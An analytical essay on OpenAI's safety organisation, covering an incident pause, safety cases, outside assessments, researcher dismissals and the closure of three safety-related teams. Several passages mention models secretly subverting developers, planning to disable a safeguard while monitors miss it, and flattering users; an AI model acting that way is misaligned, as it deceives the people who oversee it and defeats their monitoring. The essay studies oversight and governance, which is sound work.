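The decision was evidently the slow part. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, the safety, security and research teams are alerted to any likely breach of a critical security boundary and should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this incident counted as such a breach, OpenAI missed its own target by about two hours. The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, so a faster switch doesn't help while three teams are still discussing whether to use it.

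A named person responsible for deciding might have been faster. That person could work inside or outside research, as long as they were not penalized for wrongly stopping an experiment.

OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Engineers already use them in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so this was not yet a firm rule.

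One of the new outside assessments shows how such an argument could work. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. The terms quoted by Mowshowitz divide the question into four claims:

- Training did not reward the models for subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it during use by staff.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

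Each claim can fail separately. Suppose researchers plant 200 examples of a model planning to disable a safeguard, and the monitors miss 60. The other three claims may still look good, but the developers can no longer treat a lack of alarms as evidence that nothing happened. A manager who wants to continue must explain the 60 misses, which is harder than dismissing a colleague's general unease.

But the people who write a safety case can leave out awkward questions. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, so it did not monitor some training and some other uses of models with tools. Before April 2025, none of its launch tests measured flattery. Procedures are a good way to make people check for known problems, but a company still needs people with the time and freedom to look for problems it has missed.

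It also has to follow its procedures. In court, Rosie Campbell described the GPT-4 release in India and said she wanted safety processes "we know are being followed reliably", according to TechCrunch.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Safety staff are less useful if they are afraid to speak. By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told CBS News that an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct and confirmed that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

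The three described their dismissals in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he had received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

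OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the researchers had broken clear policies and that its work required a high degree of trust, but gave no specifics.

Both accounts could be largely true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule because he thinks an outside investigator needs the information. OpenAI would see a breach of trust where the researcher saw a rule that got in the way of safety. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without knowing what the three shared and what they were allowed to share.

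The dismissals' effect on colleagues doesn't depend entirely on who was right. The three feared that messages about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Without more detail, a cautious employee can't tell how much disagreement is acceptable and may voice much less. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people about their ethical concerns in software work and interviewed 21. They found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, partly because they had to consider their job security.

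A standalone team would probably not have protected the three from dismissal, because they would still have worked for OpenAI under the same confidentiality rules. The dismissals are therefore better evidence of the limits of any internal team than of the effects of the merger with research.

They also came within days of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns. The company may be more comfortable with staff who object to a model internally than with staff who share information with outsiders. Two events are too few to establish this, but the rules for OpenAI's new outside assessors also suggest it.

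In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Researchers told NPR that the programme OpenAI announced in November gave evaluators much less (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack, which OpenAI's own models can use once staff start working with them.

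If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms protect Apollo's conclusions fairly well, but they give much less protection to an employee who wants to raise a concern without OpenAI knowing.

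OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise.

### Advice, research and behaviour design

AGI Readiness's main job was to advise the company's leaders, and that work belongs outside the research group. An adviser who tells directors that the company isn't ready for its next model shouldn't have to go through a manager whose plans the adviser is criticising. The adviser does need access to training and test results, or the advice will soon be out of date.

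Independence alone won't make anyone listen. Requiring directors to answer serious warnings in writing would help, because an investigator could later see what they knew. It would also make the job less dependent on one person's relationship with the board. The same applies to keeping a company to its mission, the task Altman gave Achiam. Whoever does that job may have to object to decisions by the research, policy and sales departments, so it should not be part of any of them.

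Alignment research needs models, computing power and the help of the people who train them, so it usually makes sense to put it inside a research group. OpenAI's reportedly broken pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team suggests that protecting the computing budget matters more than protecting the team's place on the organisation chart. A fixed amount of computing power, with regular public reports on how much the researchers used, would be harder to cut back than a percentage announced once.

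Research on AI's effects on society needs less computing power and more freedom to publish. A research group isn't necessarily the worst place for it, because a department that lobbies governments may have a stronger interest in favourable results than one that trains models. The economist Tom Cunningham complained about pressure to support OpenAI's advocacy. Independent researchers with access to the company's data could do some of this research better than employees.

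Behaviour design has the most to gain from being inside a research group, because the people who shape a chatbot's manner can then question a new reward signal before it is used in training. But others should also judge whether their work is good enough.

Microsoft's early security process is a reasonable model for this. The designers would work in post-training. People with no responsibility for the launch date would set the pass mark for flattery and similar faults and run the final test. If a tester had a concern that the test did not measure, the same people could delay the launch for a few days to investigate.

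## How much can be inferred from three closures?

OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for closing AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Model Behavior. At least four explanations fit some of the facts. OpenAI's leaders may have come to care less about the work. Each team may have depended too heavily on one person. The work may have become routine enough for a larger group to take over. Or OpenAI may reorganise so often that few small teams last, whatever they do.

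### What each explanation predicts

If the teams' work lost priority, OpenAI should have done less of it after the closures and stopped hiring for it. Model Behavior doesn't fit this explanation, because OpenAI has advertised jobs on a post-training team called Personality & Model Behavior, at $295,000 to $555,000 a year, and has a second group of personality researchers working on agents. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment fit better. Nobody is known to have taken over Brundage's role advising the board or the job Altman first gave Achiam, although some of AGI Readiness's other work clearly continued.

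If a team depended on its leader, the leader should leave first, and the tasks that relied on personal relationships should disappear while the rest carry on. AGI Readiness fits this pattern closely, except that its economists had moved out before Brundage announced his resignation. Mission Alignment fits it badly, because Achiam was still at OpenAI and could have kept leading the team. Jang was also still there when Model Behavior merged into Post Training. It isn't public whether she asked to do something else before Mark Chen decided on the merger. If she did, the merger may partly have been a way to find her researchers a new manager.

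If a team's task had matured, it should have had a settled method before the team closed and a named group to continue it afterwards. Red teaming meets both conditions. Model Behavior's work went to a named group, but it is odd to call the task mature in August 2025, when OpenAI had only promised that spring to test new models for sycophancy. Nobody has described a method for keeping a company to its mission that another department could have adopted when Mission Alignment closed.

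If OpenAI reorganises all kinds of teams, units unrelated to safety should close about as often as those related to it. The three cases alone can't test this, but they should at least coincide with wider changes, and they do. AGI Readiness closed a month after the chief technology officer and two research leaders resigned. In August 2025, the month of Chen's memo about Model Behavior, the chief financial officer began reporting to Fidji Simo, the new head of applications, instead of to Altman, according to 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026). When Mission Alignment's closure became public in February 2026, TechBriefly (2026) was describing a broad reorganisation in which OpenAI had wound down several projects that did not involve language models.

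| Explanation | Prediction | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment | Model Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost priority | OpenAI does less of the work afterwards | Partly met | Unclear | Not met |
| Depended on its leader | The leader leaves OpenAI before or as the team closes | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Depended on its leader | Tasks tied to the leader disappear | Met | Unclear | Not met |
| Task matured | The method was settled beforehand | Partly met | Not met | Doubtful |
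| Task matured | A named group continues the work | Partly met | Not met | Met |
| Constant reorganisation | The closure coincides with wider changes | Met | Met | Met |

Constant reorganisation is the only explanation that fits all three closures, but its prediction is also the easiest to meet, because almost any closure at a company that reorganises every few months will coincide with some other change. A better test is to look at what happened to teams that had nothing to do with safety.

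### What else OpenAI closed

The best-known case is Sora, OpenAI's video generator. It peaked at about a million users, then fell below 500,000 while costing roughly $1 million a day, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI as the company kills its side quests*. That is more than $2 a day for each remaining user. OpenAI shut the app in April 2026 and scheduled developers' access to end in September. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power.

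OpenAI for Science, which former chief product officer Kevin Weil had led since October 2025, is a closer match to the three teams. Weil announced his departure on 17 April 2026, the same day as Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). The initiative had released a model for biology and drug discovery the day before. OpenAI divided the initiative among other research groups, and its app for scientists, Prism, went to the coding product Codex along with about ten people. So a small research group could lose its leader and be broken up within about six months, even though its subject was unlikely to embarrass the company.

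OpenAI also explained changes outside safety with an argument close to the one Chen used for moving Model Behavior and, later, the safety teams. TechBriefly reported that the company had refused or cut requests for resources from researchers working on anything other than language models. Chen replied that OpenAI was still committed to long-term research, and that combining research with products improved the science by speeding up feedback.

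Even work that OpenAI values highly has gone through this kind of change. Chris Malone, the head of data centres, left in August 2026 after 17 months. OpenAI had already put him under a vice president, and three executives now share his job, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. The Preparedness team took on a similar structure that summer, with three research leaders under the head of safety. Malone's case does not suggest that OpenAI had lost interest in data centres, since it reportedly aims to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. But it was moving from building data centres towards leasing them, so the new structure may reflect a change in the work.

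These comparisons have a timing problem. In March 2026 Simo told staff that OpenAI would concentrate on its core business and not be "distracted by side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*. OpenAI closed Sora and OpenAI for Science under that policy, but all three small teams had closed before Simo's remark. The later closures show that OpenAI is willing to break up small units of many kinds, but not that it was equally willing in October 2024, when AGI Readiness ended. There is much less evidence from that period.

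Constant reorganisation also wouldn't prove that safety-related work had kept its priority. OpenAI may have dropped video, science and advice on AGI all because none of them was likely to bring in much money soon. According to 智东西, Peebles said on leaving that a research lab can't thrive in the long run without varied exploration. If OpenAI had stopped valuing that variety, safety-related work could have lost priority along with everything else outside the main products. The comparison with other units mainly weakens the narrower accusation that OpenAI singled safety out.

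### How often leaders leave

TechRadar reported that Business Insider had counted 13 senior departures from OpenAI in 2026 by 21 August, and that Malone's brought the total to 14. At least 12 senior executives left in 2025, according to The Next Web. In July 2026, when OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees, The Information included just over 30 people on its chart of those with power at the company.

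Those lists don't cover quite the same kind of people, because some of those who left may have been too junior for the chart. If they did, OpenAI would have lost the equivalent of over 40% of its leaders in eight months. Turnover was still high enough that any small team had a good chance of losing its leader within a year or two.

Many of these exits had nothing to do with safety. Simo stepped down because of illness, and Srinivas Narayanan, who ran technology for business products, left to look after his parents. *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that OpenAI replaced Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, after less than a year. A source told Axios that people saw the departures as an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. In 2024, Altman called leadership changes natural at companies that grow so quickly, according to Quartz.

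Safety may still have lost more than its share. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) lists eight departures in 2026. Two of the eight, Johannes Heidecke and Chloé Bakalar, worked on safety or ethics. That is a quarter, compared with about 4% of all employees (200 of 4,500) who work on safety. But the eight were leaders, and it isn't known what share of OpenAI's leaders work on safety. The list also leaves out Achiam and three managers of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, who went to Meta. Adding all four would give three out of 12, which is still a quarter, but one or two more names could easily change the result.

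The post-training group is a better test of whether a team can survive without its leader. John Schulman, who had co-led it, left for Anthropic in August 2024, NBC DFW reported. Barret Zoph, whom The Information identified as head of post-training, resigned the following month. Max Schwarzer, who was leading the group by August 2025, also left for Anthropic, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026). The group survived all three departures and absorbed Model Behavior during this period.

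Safety Systems has also outlasted its leaders, passing from Lilian Weng to Heidecke and then to Saachi Jain. A team at OpenAI can therefore survive its leader's resignation, whether or not it works on safety. The company found new leaders for large groups that it needed for every release, but as far as anyone knows, it did not look for one when Brundage left. This makes it hard to tell whether a team closed because it depended on its leader or because it was a low priority, since a company that badly wants a job done will usually try to hire someone to do it.

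### Closures get more attention than new work

OpenAI has also added safety work since the first of the three closures. In December 2025 it announced a Frontier Risk Council to bring experienced cybersecurity practitioners into close contact with its staff, according to Bloomberg. In April 2026 it launched a fellowship for outside researchers working on safety and alignment, TNW reported. Strategic Futures and the programme for outside assessors followed later that year.

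These additions don't offset the closures. An advisory council or a fellowship may cost much less than a permanent team, and neither is known to do what Brundage did for the board. But if OpenAI was opening other teams at the same time, anyone who counts only the closures will get the direction of change wrong.

Journalists have good reason to report the closure of a safety team, which may warn the public of a problem, but little reason to report that a team spent another month testing models. Greg Brockman complained to the Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted by TechRadar, that because of the attention on his company, "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise". He had an interest in making the exits look less important, but the coverage of Preparedness partly supports his complaint. TNW admitted that it had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its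 article on the team's reported end, and that it should have asked.

The choice of examples also affects how much the closures look like a pattern. In July 2026 TNW described a pattern made up of Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. A month later it called Preparedness the third safety structure OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and left out Mission Alignment. Neither list included Model Behavior. All of these teams are reasonable examples, but a writer who can choose among them will usually find three that fit a pattern.

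Readers who followed only the news about departures might think OpenAI's safety effort had nearly vanished, but the company's own publicity has the opposite bias. Its *Safety* news page lists things the company wants people to know about, including new protections for teenagers and Control Room, the system for stopping research models. Someone who read only that page would probably think the safety effort had never lost anything.

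### What three closures are worth

Some invented numbers help show how little three cases can establish. Suppose an ordinary small unit at a fast-moving company has a 35% chance of closing in any year, and a unit that its leaders neglect has a 60% chance. The three closures became public over about 16 months, or four-thirds of a year. If the yearly chance of closing is *p*, the chance of closing within that time is

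1 − (1 − *p*)^(4/3).

This comes to 44% for the ordinary unit and 71% for the neglected one, so a closure is about 1.6 times as likely if the higher rate is the true one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should, after seeing one closure, raise the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 62%, which is a fairly small change.

Three independent closures would count for more, because their effects on the odds multiply. Together they would raise the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 4.2. The person who started at 50% would then be at 81%, and a more sceptical person who started at 20% would be at 51%.

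Even 4.2 is too high for OpenAI. The calculation assumes that somebody picked three teams in October 2024 and then tracked them, but people became interested in these three because they had closed. The calculation should also include the teams that survived. An ordinary unit has a 56% chance of lasting 16 months and a neglected one only 29%, so each survivor roughly halves the odds of the higher closure rate.

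| Similar teams that survived | Effect of all the cases on the odds of the higher rate |
|---|---|
| None | Multiplied by 4.2 |
| Two | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| Four | Multiplied by 0.3 |

If two teams survived, the evidence is almost useless, and if four did, it favours the ordinary rate by about three to one. Outsiders don't know how many small teams doing similar work OpenAI had in October 2024, so they can't tell which row applies.

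The closures were also linked. Mission Alignment took over projects from AGI Readiness, the same few executives ran the company throughout, and all three teams faced the same pressure from competitors. If one change of strategy caused all three closures, they would count as roughly one, and the factor would fall from 4.2 towards 1.6 even before accounting for the teams that survived.

Even a high closure rate wouldn't show why the teams closed. Teams that depend on one person probably close more often than others, and so do teams whose task is nearly finished. Three closures can make neglect a somewhat more likely explanation, but the number alone isn't enough to distinguish neglect from those other causes.

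### Evidence that would tell more

Budgets would be the most useful evidence, provided they tracked spending by task rather than by team. Suppose OpenAI spent $10 million on shaping its models' personality in the year before the merger. If post-training then spent $15 million on the same work, the task was absorbed, whereas spending of $4 million would mean it had lost priority, even if every researcher kept a job. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and a prospectus may eventually show its total research spending, but companies rarely publish figures for such small groups.

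Figures for computing power need the same care. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* is about extra computing power for monitoring the models OpenAI is running now, whereas the company's pledge to Superalignment was for research on future systems. OpenAI could increase one while cutting the other, and a single total for "safety" would hide the change.

Headcounts are useful if they cover the same task each year, but nobody has published an update of the 2024 estimate of AGI safety staff that Goldman reported. They also need to be compared with OpenAI's total staff, which grew from about 1,700 in October 2024 to 4,500 in July 2026. A group of ten would have had to grow to 26 over that period to keep its share.

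Publications are easier to find but easy to misread. OpenAI's safety news page includes the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, which the company labels a product. Counting posts would give that launch the same weight as a study of how AI affects jobs. It would be more informative to follow one subject, such as the economic effects of future systems, and see whether OpenAI still publishes on it and whether some results are awkward for the company.

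OpenAI's old and new safety rules can also be compared. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If safety methods have matured, the new version should be more specific about tests and who has to act on the results. Vaguer requirements or more exceptions would suggest that safety has lost priority.

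The most useful evidence about an advisory team such as AGI Readiness would be a record of its advice and what happened next, but OpenAI has not published one.

Such a record would have to include advice that the company rejected, because a dramatic decision can be misleading by itself. Axios reported that, in the week of OpenAI's August 2026 pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. If that is true, OpenAI's pause may partly reflect weaker safeguards, and not only a high priority on safety.

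Suppose AGI Readiness gave the board ten warnings in its last year, and the directors acted on four. If other managers gave the board nine warnings the following year and the directors again acted on four, the team's advisory work probably continued after it closed. If the board received only one warning, that work had mostly stopped, even if every former member of the team still worked at OpenAI.
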